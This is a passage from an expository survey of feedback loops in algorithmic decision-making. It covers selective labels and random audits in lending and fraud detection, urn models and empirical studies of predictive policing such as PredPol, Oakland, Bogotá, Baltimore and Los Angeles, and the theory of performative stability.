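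In the long run, the model stays within κ / (1 − η) of the stable one. This is an upper bound, but it has the same form as the resting error b / (1 − k) of a simple loop with biased data. With κ at 0.05 and η at 0.8, the bound is 0.25. Valdrighi and colleagues do not prove that the model converges. The limits l and u can jump between applicants who are almost alike, and the convergence proof needs a loss without such jumps, so the model could keep moving within the bound.

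Decisions can also be bad when the distance is short. If the lender in the two-type example knows nothing about the people it refuses and uses limits of 0 and 1, the worst-case formula gives θ = log(10/9), or about 0.105, whatever the value of B. This is a far better parameter than B, but it is still positive, so the lender still refuses 90% of its applicants. If the lender can be sure that at least one in nine of the refused would repay, the same formula returns θ to 0 and everyone gets a loan.

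#### The lending simulation

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method on simulated lending with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. The starting credit scores came from FICO data. This time the population reacted. After each round, applicants' scores rose or fell according to their chance of repaying and the model's prediction. The lender accepted anyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 50%. The training penalised differences between the average scores of Black and white applicants. The true value of L was 0.15.

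| Value of L that the lender used | Average loss after deployment | Distance from the stable model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (correct) | 0.336 | 0.212 |
| 50% too high | 0.336 | 0.282 |
| 50% too low | 0.336 | 0.159 |
| 0.287, estimated from 2,000 random acceptances | 0.337 | 0.363 |

By the end, the lower and upper limits for refused applicants averaged 0.16 and 0.24, so the lender had a fairly precise estimate for people it had never lent to. The method came closer to the stable model than any other method compared. Retraining on accepted cases alone did worse, and using accepted cases from the last three rounds made almost no difference, as the theory of censored data suggests.

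The distance from the stable model more than doubles between the table's best and worst rows, while the loss hardly changes. The theorem controls this distance, but it is a poor guide to what a lender's errors cost. Setting L too low voids the guarantee, yet it gave the best distance because the narrower limits happened to remain correct for most applicants.

The method's main weakness is its reliance on L. Two populations can behave identically above the threshold and differently below it, so the lender cannot learn how quickly repayment changes below it from accepted cases, however many there are. The lender needs an expert's judgement or must accept some applicants at random. Even random acceptances give a cautious estimate of L, which was 0.457 with 200 acceptances and still 0.207 with 10,000.

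### Random audits and how to weight them

A lender can collect the missing outcomes with an audit sample, accepting some applicants below the threshold at random and recording whether they repay. Kilbertus and colleagues show that, in principle, a lender can learn the best rule from such data as long as every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance. The chance can differ between applicants, and a fixed schedule would also work, such as accepting every hundredth applicant regardless of score.

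The lender accepts few audited cases, so it has to correct for their underrepresentation in the data. Inverse-probability weighting does this by counting each accepted case 1/π times, where π was its probability of acceptance. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 applicants score above the threshold and are accepted, and 5,400 of them repay. The lender also audits the 4,000 below the threshold by accepting 5% of them at random, and 120 of these 200 people repay. Each audited case counts 20 times, so an estimated 2,400 applicants below the threshold would repay, and the estimated overall repayment rate is 78%. Without weights, the lender would calculate 5,520 out of 6,200, or 89%.

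If π is zero for some applicants, no weight can represent them. In the simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, a rival method that combined weighting with predicted outcomes needed a positive acceptance probability for every applicant, but a threshold gives refused applicants a probability of zero. The researchers used the model's predicted repayment probability instead, and the method diverged. Randomising only among cases that have passed the threshold doesn't help either. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) makes this point about AI agents in which a learned gate blocks low-scoring actions. A blocked action never runs, so its score is never corrected, however much the gate randomises among the rest.

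Weighting also assumes that the records contain every reason for the decision that bears on the outcome. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) requires both conditions for an exact estimate. An automatic threshold uses only recorded features, so it satisfies the second condition, but it violates the first. Human decision-makers tend to have the opposite problem. Two judges may treat similar defendants differently, so both decisions occur, but each may have noticed something in court that nobody wrote down. In that case, the paper's method can give only a range of possible answers.

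#### The fraud detector with audits

The fraud detector that reset its threshold to the 99th percentile of the cases it had passed ended up flagging everything. Suppose its operator now adds a random fraction e of the flagged cases to the calibration data, whatever their outcome, and counts each one once. If the detector passes a share p of all cases, the calibration data contain p + e(1 − p), and the next threshold passes 99% of that. The share passed stops falling when

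p = 0.99 × (p + e(1 − p)), and so p = 0.99e / (0.01 + 0.99e).

| Flagged cases audited | Share passed, unweighted | Share passed, correctly weighted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | not possible |
| 1% | 49.7% | 99% |
| 10% | 90.8% | 99% |
| 50% | 98.0% | 99% |
| 100% | 99.0% | 99% |

Auditing 1% of the flagged cases prevents the total collapse, but the detector still ends up flagging half of all transactions. Auditing 10% leaves it flagging about 9% of transactions, nine times its target. In both cases the flagging rate settles and stays too high. With 1% auditing, it takes about 34 rounds to get halfway to its final level, so an operator might not notice the problem for some time.

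If each audited case counts 1/e times, the audited cases represent all the flagged ones, and the calibration data represent all incoming transactions. On average, the share passed then returns to 99% in one round, but results vary when there are few audits. With 1,000 transactions per round, the detector should flag ten, and a 1% audit would check none of them in about nine rounds out of ten. In those rounds, the threshold falls as it did before. When the operator does audit a case, it counts as 100 transactions, and the threshold jumps to that case's score. To reduce these swings, the operator could pool audits from many rounds or audit a larger share.

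### What random acceptance costs

Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021), in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, study the trade-off between checks and mistakes in a related setting, where a system learns the right answer only for cases it sends to a resource-intensive check. If it checks a random fraction p of cases, it catches a faulty rule after roughly 1/p mistakes. Over T cases, it makes about pT random checks. With a million cases, checking 1% means 10,000 checks and about 100 mistakes per faulty rule, while checking 0.1% means 1,000 checks and about 1,000 mistakes. They prove that no method can improve on this trade-off in how the two totals grow with T, so an operator can only choose how to balance checks against mistakes.

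Each check a lender makes is a loan that its model predicts will lose money. The lender can reduce the cost by accepting only people who narrowly missed the threshold. In the 2025 paper, Yang and colleagues prove that this bounded exploration still recovers the correct estimates if the scores follow a single-peaked distribution with one unknown parameter. The 2024 paper doesn't assume a known shape, and in its setting the error below the exploration floor never goes away. So the cheaper audit works to the extent that near misses are informative about applicants with lower scores. A lender can also offer very small loans, which cost less when they fail. Small loans are a noisier test, since someone might repay a small loan and default on a large one, and Yang and colleagues find that they correct the estimates more slowly.

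In a numerical example, Yang and colleagues find that their 2024 bound improves only once the lender accepts about 10% of the near misses in the exploration range, and that accepting 20% is nearly as good as accepting them all. Under one assumed cost function, the best acceptance rate is 11.75%. These figures are not general advice. The 10% minimum arises because splitting the data into three regions loosens the bound, so it applies to the guarantee and not necessarily to the estimates.

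Whether a lender should pay to learn about applicants depends partly on how it values future profits. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) considers a group whose members all have the same unknown chance of repaying. Each loan improves the lender's estimate of that chance, but the lender learns nothing by refusing. If the lender discounts future profits, the best policy is to be lenient at first, become stricter as evidence accumulates, and stop lending for good once the estimate falls too low. If it cares about average profit over an unlimited future, it should never stop completely, because a finite cost of learning averages out to zero over endless applicants.

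A profit-maximising lender can therefore knowingly accept the risk of refusing a creditworthy group forever. Wei sets the loss from a refusal to zero because it can't be known without the outcome, but acknowledges that the refused person probably loses something. A regulator who counted that loss would want more exploration than the lender does.

### Where random acceptance may be unacceptable

Random acceptance means that two people with identical records can get different answers. In lending, this is fairly easy to defend, since the alternative is to refuse both based on an untested estimate. But a borrower who defaults on an audit loan is left with a damaged credit record. The lender can limit that harm by keeping the loans small.

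Random audits are harder to justify in bail decisions. Kilbertus and colleagues reject full randomisation there because it would mean "releasing defendants by a coin flip". Outcomes are missing only for the people whom judges detain, so an audit would have to release some defendants whom the court considers dangerous, but it would not have to jail anyone at random. The risk would fall on possible victims who never agreed to take part. A low audit rate would mean fewer such releases, but the same objection would apply to each one. Kilbertus and colleagues leave the question to a wider ethical debate.

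Researchers can sometimes use existing variation instead of running an experiment. Courts may assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others, so researchers can observe what happens when lenient judges release the kind of defendant whom strict judges detain. But they learn nothing about defendants whom even the most lenient judge would detain. Evaluating a new AI system for such decisions is even harder. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the available data come from the same human decision process that the system is supposed to improve.

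For some medical decisions, neither an audit nor natural variation can supply the missing outcomes. If doctors withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest because they expect no recovery, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) separates such patients by whether their outcome is certain. It evaluates models in the usual way when the outcome is certain, and otherwise compares their predictions with clinical experts' judgments of what would have happened. These judgments are probably the best evidence available, but they cannot replace an audit sample. If the experts share the pessimism that led the doctors to stop treatment, a model with the same bias will appear accurate.

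## Predictive policing: the model and the evidence

Place-based predictive policing software divides a city into small areas and uses past crime records to predict how much crime will occur in each. Officers then spend more time in the areas where it predicts more crime. They tend to record more crime where they patrol, and those records go into the next prediction, so the software's predictions can affect the data it later uses.

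These systems rarely have a fixed decision threshold. A force that can cover 24 areas per shift patrols the 24 with the highest scores. The threshold is then the 24th-highest score, which moves whenever the scores change, as it does for a lender with a quota. Simpler models have no cut-off and assign patrols in proportion to each area's predicted crime rate. Drift therefore appears as a change in which areas are patrolled or in each area's share of the patrols.

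### How PredPol chooses where to send patrols

Much of the research concerns PredPol, an American company founded in 2012 that published its algorithm. The method comes from the study of earthquakes, in which one shock makes others nearby more likely. PredPol divides a city into square boxes. The score of box n at time t is

λ_n(t) = μ_n + the sum of θω × e^(−ω(t − t_i)) over all earlier crimes recorded in the box.

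Here μ_n is the box's background rate and t_i is the time of an earlier crime. Each crime immediately raises the score by θω, and ω controls how quickly that increase fades. If θ were 0.3 and ω were 0.1 per day, a burglary would add 0.03 expected crimes per day to its box's score, and half of the increase would be gone after a week. The formula uses no information about residents, but its inputs are recorded crimes, which depend on where officers go and who calls the police.

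*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) describes how a large American police force used the software. The boxes were 500 feet square, and the 24 highest-scoring boxes in each district went onto a map for the next shift. Officers were supposed to visit them between calls.

It is hard to establish how widely police use such software in 2026. Jabri reports that nearly 60 American cities used PredPol in 2015. Upturn's *Stuck in a Pattern* (2016) surveyed the 50 largest American forces and found that at least 20 had used some predictive system. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) dates Baltimore's use of predictive models from about 2018. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists two deployed examples: PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, and a West Midlands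 Police model in England that predicts knife crime. The list does not establish that either is still running.

### One officer and two areas

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the problem to one officer and two areas, A and B. The paper distinguishes discovered incidents, which an officer comes across on patrol, from reported incidents, which residents bring to the police. Only discovered incidents depend on where the officer goes, so the simplest version of the model leaves reports out.

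The model treats the crime records as an urn that holds one ball for each recorded crime, labelled A or B.

1. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, patrols the area on its label and puts the ball back.
2. The officer finds a crime with probability λ_A in area A and λ_B in area B.
3. If the officer finds one, a new ball with that area's label goes into the urn.

The goal is for each area's share of the patrols to match its share of the crime. Let x be the share of balls labelled A, which is also the chance that the officer goes there. The next recorded crime comes from A with probability

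xλ_A / (xλ_A + (1 − x)λ_B).

If the two crime rates are equal, they cancel and this probability is just x. An area that gets 70% of the patrols supplies 70% of the new records on average, which appears to justify sending it 70% of the patrols. The loop has a gain of 1, so nothing pulls the allocation back towards 50%. It does settle eventually, because each new ball makes up a smaller part of a fuller urn. If the urn starts with n_A and n_B balls, the long-run share of A is a random draw from the distribution

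Beta(n_A, n_B), which has a mean of n_A / (n_A + n_B).

If the urn starts with one ball of each kind, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with ten of each, the final share has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points around 50%. More starting records make the result less random, but they also preserve any imbalance they contain. An urn that starts with 609 balls for A and 379 for B ends up with about 62% for A, give or take 1.5 points, even though the areas have the same amount of crime.

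Unequal crime rates make the outcome more extreme. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. B has 52.4% of the crime, so it should get 52.4% of the patrols. But at that allocation, B would supply 54.8% of the new records, because it has both more crime per visit and more visits. Patrols would shift further towards B, and so would the records. B's share of patrols would stay the same only at 0% or 100%. Ensign and colleagues prove that this runaway feedback ends with B getting all the patrols with probability 1, even though its crime rate is only one percentage point higher.

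However, the proof describes the limit, which the urn can take a very long time to approach. Ignoring chance, the number of A balls grows in proportion to the number of B balls raised to the power λ_A/λ_B, which is 10/11 here. Starting from ten balls of each kind, the urn must hold about 30,000 balls before B has twice as many as A. An officer who finds a crime roughly every ten days would take around 800 years to reach that point. If the rates were 10% and 20%, it would take about eight months. The theorem is therefore most worrying where discovery rates differ a lot, and a gap as small as the one in its best-known example would hardly matter within the life of any police software.

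### Adding the crimes that residents report

Real systems also use reports from residents, who can call the police wherever the officer happens to be. Suppose the system gives discovered incidents a weight of w_d and reported ones a weight of w_r, and the two weights add up to 1. Residents report crimes at rates r_A and r_B, and officers discover them at rates d_A and d_B in the area they visit. The allocation stops moving when A's share of the new records equals its share of the patrols:

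x = (w_r r_A + x w_d d_A) / (w_r(r_A + r_B) + x w_d d_A + (1 − x) w_d d_B).

Write R for w_r(r_A + r_B), the total weight of the reports, and Δ for w_d(d_B − d_A), the weighted difference in discoveries. The condition becomes

Δx² − (Δ + R)x + w_r r_A = 0,

and the solution that Ensign and colleagues give is

x = ν − √(ν² − w_r r_A / Δ), where ν = 1/2 + R / (2Δ).

This solution assumes that B has the higher discovery rate. With the labels the other way round, it produces a negative share.

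Ensign and colleagues tried the model on drug crime data for Oakland, California, from Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016). They compared the two areas with the most recorded incidents, which they named Top1 and Top2. The estimates from survey data were 3.69 drug incidents per day in Top1 and 2.82 in Top2, so Top1 should get 56.7% of the patrols. Top2 is area A because it has the lower rate. If both kinds of incident occur at these rates and have equal weight, then R = 3.255, Δ = 0.435 and ν = 4.241. The formula gives x = 0.401, which leaves Top1 with 59.9% of the patrols.

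The error depends heavily on the weights.

| Weight on discovered incidents | Long-run share of patrols in Top1 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 56.7% (correct) |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 90% | 77.6% |
| 99% | 96.9% |
| 100% | 100% |

With equal weights, the loop converges to a value only 3.2 points too high. The general formula for a loop with biased data gives the same answer. At the correct allocation, 58.9% of the weighted records would come from Top1, which is 2.2 points too high. The gain near the equilibrium is about 0.32, so the formula gives an error of 2.2 / (1 − 0.32), or about 3.2 points. Reports keep the allocation stable, and it runs away only if they have almost no weight.

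Ensign and colleagues also simulated these urns 1,000 times, for 1,000 days each. They gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to imitate a system that uses only recent data. When they updated the urns only with discovered incidents, Top1 still ended up with all the patrols. Forgetting old data can stop a recommender's estimates from growing forever, but it doesn't help here, because the new records that replace the old ones come from the same lopsided patrols.

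### A filter for discovered incidents

As a remedy, Ensign and colleagues propose a filter that discards some discovered incidents before they reach the model. If the officer had a 90% chance of going to A today and finds a crime there, the filter has a 90% chance of discarding the record. A crime found in B, where the officer had a 10% chance of going, has only a 10% chance of being discarded.

To see why this works, suppose crime is equally common in both areas and the officer finds a crime on 20% of visits. Over 1,000 days, the officer makes 900 visits to A and records 180 crimes, and makes 100 visits to B and records 20. The filter keeps about 10% of A's records and 90% of B's, leaving 18 for each. In general, the expected number of records kept per day is

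x × λ_A × (1 − x) from A, and (1 − x) × λ_B × x from B.

The factor x(1 − x) appears in both, so the remaining records are in the ratio λ_A to λ_B whatever the allocation. Inverse-probability weighting corrects the same imbalance by changing how much each record counts. The filter is easier to add to commercial software, since the police can apply it to the data without access to the model. Its drawback is that it discards data, 164 of 200 records in this example.

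Ensign and colleagues tested the filter on PredPol's published algorithm as well as on urns. Each simulated day, the algorithm trained on the previous 180 days of incidents and predicted a crime rate for each of two areas. A random draw then sent the officer to one of them, with probability proportional to its predicted rate. They ran 300 simulations of one year each. Without the filter, the allocation varied wildly from run to run and did not converge to the true shares. With the filter, it fluctuated around them, though it remained noisy. When they added reported incidents, the unfiltered version still predicted the wrong ratio, and filtering the incidents discovered by the officer again brought the predictions close to the correct one.

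The unfiltered PredPol runs are less clear-cut than the urn theorem. They show that the algorithm fails to learn the crime rates from its own patrols, but not that it settles on one area. The runs also cover only a year, which may be too short to show where the allocation would end up.

The filter depends on several conditions that are hard to meet in practice. Officers must discover crimes, and residents must report them, at rates proportional to the true crime rate. The system must know each area's chance of being patrolled, and that chance must never be zero. Patrols must not change the amount of crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that reporting is uneven in reality and that their remedies might therefore fail.

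If officers follow a ranked cut-off strictly, always patrolling the top 24 boxes and never the others, the patrol probabilities are 1 and 0. The filter would then discard every incident that officers discovered in the top boxes, and they would discover none elsewhere, so only residents' reports would remain. (In practice, officers skip some marked boxes and pass through unmarked ones, but the force in Jabri's study kept no records of where its cars went.) A force with a hard cut-off might as well exclude discovered incidents from the start, which sets w_d to zero and removes this feedback loop. The residents' reports may still be inaccurate.

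### Records that are skewed before any feedback

Police records can misdirect patrols even if the patrols never affect the records. Lum and Isaac compared Oakland's police records of drug crime with their own estimates of drug use, which combined a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Two largely non-white, low-income parts of Oakland had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them, but estimated drug use was spread across the whole city.

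They then ran PredPol's algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups. These rates are hypothetical because Oakland's police considered PredPol but turned it down, as Motherboard's *Minority Retort* recounts. The Markup (2021) points out that the study used none of the company's actual predictions. Independent researchers have rarely been able to examine any, because vendors do not publish their raw data.

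PredPol mainly objected that it did not use data on drug offences or arrests. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the Oakland data included reported incidents that did not lead to an arrest. The study used drug crime because health surveys provided an independent estimate to compare with police records. Lum argued that records of other crimes would also be uneven, because residents of some areas call the police more readily than residents of others.

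Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested that argument by simulating crime in Bogotá, Colombia. They used a survey of about 10,000 people to find the share of residents in each of 19 districts who had been victims of crime, and the share of victims who had told the police. Reporting rates ranged from 13% to 33%. The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes to match these figures and trained a model similar to PredPol's on about four years of them. On each of the next 189 days, they selected the 50 one-square-kilometre cells with the highest predictions, which covered about 5.7% of the city. They repeated the simulation 50 times. Patrols had no effect on the data, so there was no feedback loop.

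A model trained on all crimes selected about the right number of cells in every district, but one trained only on reported crimes did not. Usaquén had the highest victimisation rate in the city and the lowest reporting rate, 13%, and the second model selected on average only 20.4% of the correct number of cells there. In Kennedy, where victims reported 28% of crimes, it selected 126.1% of the correct number.

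Using only reported crimes also made the cut-off stricter in some districts than in others. When the model had complete data, a cell in any district needed about 0.5 expected crimes per day to make the top 50. (The figure is low because the researchers scaled the population down.) With reported crimes only, a cell needed 0.73 in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe but 0.27 in Kennedy, so the same rank cut-off was 2.7 times as strict in Rafael Uribe Uribe as in Kennedy.

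Dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate brought the number of selected cells closer to the truth. But it could not reliably identify the right cells, because the survey gave one reporting rate for the whole district and the model had to choose between cells within it. To correct this fully, a police force would need to survey hundreds of small areas separately.

Patrols would not correct such an error either, even if officers found crimes at the same rate everywhere. Suppose two areas have equal crime, but 28% of crimes are reported in one and 13% in the other. Patrols allocated by reports alone would be split 68% to 32%. If officers discover crimes at equal rates in both areas, then Δ is zero, and the urn equation reduces to x = r_A / (r_A + r_B). Discovered incidents are then divided between the areas in the same proportion as patrols, so the long-run split is still 68%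 to 32%, however much weight discovered incidents have, as long as reports have some.

### Simulations in which patrols change the records

Lum and Isaac added feedback to their Oakland study by assuming that officers find more crime wherever the algorithm sends them. For each day of 2011, they increased the number of recorded crimes in the targeted squares by 20% and fed the extra crimes into later predictions. The extra crimes widened the gap between the predicted crime rates of targeted and other squares. This result doesn't depend on their estimates of drug use.

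The simulation's result depends on the assumption that recorded crime rises by 20% in the squares the algorithm targets. The increase applies to each day's original records, so a square targeted every day would end up with 20% more recorded crime, not an ever-growing amount. The simulation shows the direction of the feedback under that assumption, but it provides little evidence about the feedback's size and none that it grows without limit.

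Chapman and colleagues (2022), as described by Semsar and colleagues, tested whether PredPol would create hotspots where none existed. They used three sets of crime data: one spread at random, one mostly uniform with two hotspots, and one from the English county of Kent. Each simulated day, police went to the ten regions with the highest scores. After 48 days, clearer hotspots had formed in all three datasets. Chapman and colleagues blamed the model. Semsar and colleagues object that a force with ten patrols must choose ten regions even if all regions score the same, so the shortage of police could be responsible.

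When Chapman and colleagues removed the feedback from the simulation with random crimes, no hotspots formed. The model was the same with and without feedback, so it could not have produced the hotspots by itself. In the urn with equal crime rates, accidental early differences similarly persist once patrols start generating the records. A ranked cut-off probably makes this worse, because a tiny lead in the scores can decide whether a region gets a patrol.

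#### The Baltimore study

None of these simulations compares predictive policing with what a force would otherwise do. Many forces already practise hot-spot policing, which uses a simple density map to send officers to places with many recent crimes. Semsar and colleagues used real crime records from Baltimore to compare simulations of PredPol's algorithm and two density maps, one based on the past month of records and the other on a longer history, starting with the previous year.

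The simulation covered 300 days from 1 January 2019, and they ran it 20 times in each of eight scenarios. The scenarios combined 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and records with or without residents' reports. When the scenario included reports, each crime had a 40% chance of reaching the police that way. If there were k officers in a neighbourhood, they detected each crime there with probability

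1 − 0.5^k.

One officer would detect half the crimes, and three would detect 87.5%. These detections went into the records that determined the next day's patrols.

On average over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight scenarios. It also had the smallest gap in police presence relative to crime between Black and white neighbourhoods in six of them. But its allocation across individual neighbourhoods became more unequal over time in all eight scenarios, compared with six for the one-month map and three for the longer one. By the last day, the longer map was the most accurate method in six scenarios.

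Feedback therefore affects old-fashioned crime maps as well as predictive software, so a force that replaces its software with a one-month map may not escape it. The map covering a longer period drifted more slowly, which fits the urn model, where each new record matters less when there are many old ones. PredPol did better on average but worsened faster, so its ranking depends partly on how long the simulation lasts. Semsar and colleagues chose not to extend the simulation because a longer one would have made it harder to separate real changes in crime from feedback.

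The direction of the drift also varied. When PredPol used only aggravated assaults, it sent a growing share of patrols to Black neighbourhoods. When it used all crimes, patrols shifted towards white neighbourhoods in most scenarios, and the neighbourhoods most often over-policed relative to their crime included Mount Vernon and Canton, both of which the study classifies as white. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most simulations. The racial gap sometimes narrowed for a while as patrols moved from one group's neighbourhoods to the other's. A feedback loop amplifies whatever differences the records contain, so one cannot infer from the Oakland result which residents another city's system would over-police.

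Semsar and colleagues treated the city's crime database as a complete list of crimes, although earlier policing had partly determined what it contained. They also assumed that every neighbourhood had the same reporting rate, which the Bogotá survey suggests is unrealistic, and that patrols never deter crime.

### The Los Angeles trial

The strongest experimental evidence on bias comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed the arrests. Brantingham and Mohler also co-founded PredPol. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. The map came at random from either the algorithm or a human crime analyst, and the officers did not know which. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and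 theft from vehicles.

The number of arrests inside the boxes changed between the two kinds of day, but the proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40).

| Division | Arrests in boxes, analyst's map | Arrests in boxes, algorithm's map | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, analyst / algorithm |
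|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 / 8.5 |
| North Hollywood (adjusted for the number of days) | 34 | 57 | 7.0 / 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 / 10.7 |

Arrests roughly doubled in the boxes the algorithm chose, but those boxes also had two to three times as much reported crime. Arrests were no more common relative to crime. The total number of arrests in each division did not change significantly.

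This is good evidence against a large, immediate effect on the racial mix of arrests, but the trial did not test whether patrols become more concentrated over time. It switched between maps from day to day within the same division, so crimes reported while one map was in use could enter the records behind both. If those records had gradually drawn patrols towards one neighbourhood, the drift would have affected the algorithm's map and probably the analyst's as well, and comparing the two would have hidden much of it. To detect the drift, an experiment would have to keep the records separate, for example by assigning whole divisions to one method for several years and tracking where the patrols went.

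The racial mix of arrests is also the wrong outcome for detecting feedback. If a neighbourhood's share of patrols rose from 20% to 60% while arrests everywhere kept the same racial mix, a test based on that mix would not detect the change. Conversely, an algorithm could change who gets arrested on its first day of use, without any feedback.

Isaac (2018), one of the two researchers behind the Oakland study, makes further criticisms of the trial in the dissertation *Human in the Loop*. The trial's analysis pooled arrests for every kind of offence, although the algorithm predicted only three, and it used raw counts without accounting for each division's population. Isaac also notes that failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none. This matters most inside the boxes, where there were few arrests. In Southwest, for example, Black people accounted for 70% of the 102 arrests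 in the analyst's boxes and 76% of the 208 in the algorithm's. With so few arrests, chance could easily produce such a gap, but so could a modest real effect.

### What patrols do to real crime records

The simulations assume that more patrols lead to more recorded crime. If patrols deter crime instead, they reduce the number of records and the feedback becomes negative. Jabri estimated the actual effect at a force that serves more than a million people, using a change to its PredPol settings in November 2019. The force added home and business burglaries to the crimes used in its predictions, which changed the boxes on officers' maps. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes without showing them to officers, so Jabri could compare boxes shown to officers with similar boxes that were not.

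Putting a box on the map reduced serious property and violent crime there by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, or nearly a third. Crime did not appear to move to the surrounding boxes. Calls about gunshots roughly doubled, rising by 0.5 to 0.6 per 1,000 boxes, perhaps because residents were more willing to call with police nearby or because officers heard the shots themselves. There was weaker evidence of a rise in recorded traffic incidents, which police mostly discover when they stop a driver.

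Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on which crimes go into the predictions. This force used both gunshot calls, which its patrols increased, and several kinds of serious crime, which they reduced. The reduction was about five times as large as the increase, so the overall feedback was negative if the model gave the two similar weight.

Other evidence on both effects is mixed. RAND evaluated a randomised trial of predictive policing in Shreveport, Louisiana, and found no statistical evidence that crime fell, according to Akpinar and colleagues. They also cite a trial in Pittsburgh in which serious violence fell by 34% in temporary hotspots. Officers in that trial made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols, so a system that learned from those arrests would have had almost nothing to amplify.

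In Jabri's data, the original settings selected 1,924 different boxes at least once for the day shift between May 2019 and March 2020. Nearly half were on the list for fewer than six shifts, and about 6% were on it for more than 100. Most boxes therefore did not get stuck above the cut-off. The persistent ones might have stayed on the list because of a feedback loop, or simply because they had more crime.

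*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* notes that The Markup's investigation of real PredPol predictions found they were often orders of magnitude higher in neighbourhoods that were not predominantly white. The finding does not show how much of this disparity in where the software sent police came from feedback, the original records, or real differences in crime. Separating these causes would require shift-by-shift records of where officers actually went and a measure of crime that does not depend on the police.

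## Performative stability: when retraining stops changing the model

Predictive policing is one case of a general problem in which a model and its training data keep changing each other. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) worked out when retraining stops changing the model. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Their framework covers credit scores, crime maps and recommendations because it does not specify how people respond to the model.

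### The distribution map and the stable point

A model has parameters θ. For a lender, θ might be the weights in its scoring formula, or just its threshold. The distribution map D maps each θ to D(θ), the distribution of the data the lender would collect after deploying the model with those parameters. The map can describe changes in who applies, what they report about themselves and whether they repay.

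The basic framework assumes that deploying a given model always produces the same data, whatever the lender deployed before. This is a simplification, because real applicants may stay away for years after a refusal.

Retraining replaces the current model θ(t) with the one that has the lowest average loss on D(θ(t)). If this returns the same model, the model is performatively stable. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), describes a simple check in which the operator collects data while the model is running, fits the best model to those data and sees whether it beats the current one. The survey compares stable models to echo chambers, because the data contain nothing that contradicts the model.

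A small example from Perdomo and colleagues, retold here with borrowers, shows how a model reaches such a point. There are two types of borrower, x = 1 and x = −1. The model predicts that a borrower will default with probability 1/2 + θx, and the true probability is

1/2 + μx + εθx,

where μ is the real difference between the types and ε is the strength of the prediction's own effect, perhaps through the interest rate. Let both be 0.2. Before the lender has a model, 70% of the first type and 30% of the second default, so the first model has θ = 0.2. Once the lender deploys it, the rates become 74% and 26%. The next model has θ = 0.24, the one after that has 0.248, and the sequence converges to μ / (1 − ε), or 0.25. The stable model predicts default rates of 75% and 25% and is exactly right, although its own predictions have moved each rate by five percentage points.

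Economists had debated whether such predictions were possible long before machine learning. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that public economic forecasts would defeat themselves, because people would act on them. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied with an argument that can be drawn as a graph of the outcome against the forecast, with both running from 0 to 1. If the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, the curve crosses the square from left to right without a break, so it must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast. A forecast at that point comes true even after it is published. The argument proves that a stable forecast exists, but not that retraining will find it.

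### When retraining converges

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which it does. The condition combines three numbers.

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how much the data respond to the model. The distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. (The distance between two distributions is the "earth mover's" distance, the smallest average distance by which one must move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.)
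- Smoothness, β, limits how much the fit responds to the data. If a data point moves by one unit, the slope of the loss at any given model changes by at most β.
- Strong convexity, γ, measures how firmly the data pin down the best model. The loss is shaped like a bowl, and its slope rises by at least γ for each unit of distance from the bottom.

If εβ/γ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point:

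distance after t rounds ≤ (εβ/γ)^t × initial distance.

The proof compares two deployed models, θ and θ′, and the models G(θ) and G(θ′) that result from retraining on their data.

1. G(θ′) lies at the bottom of the bowl for the data that θ′ produces, so the slope of the loss there is zero.
2. Now keep G(θ′) but switch to the data that θ produces. The data move by at most ε × |θ − θ′|, so the slope at G(θ′) can rise from zero to at most εβ × |θ − θ′|.
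3. The bottom of the new bowl is G(θ). By strong convexity, the slope at G(θ′) is at least γ × |G(θ) − G(θ′)|.
4. Therefore |G(θ) − G(θ′)| ≤ (εβ/γ) × |θ − θ′|.

Retraining brings any two models closer together by at least this factor. Since retraining doesn't change the stable model, it moves every other model closer to the stable one.

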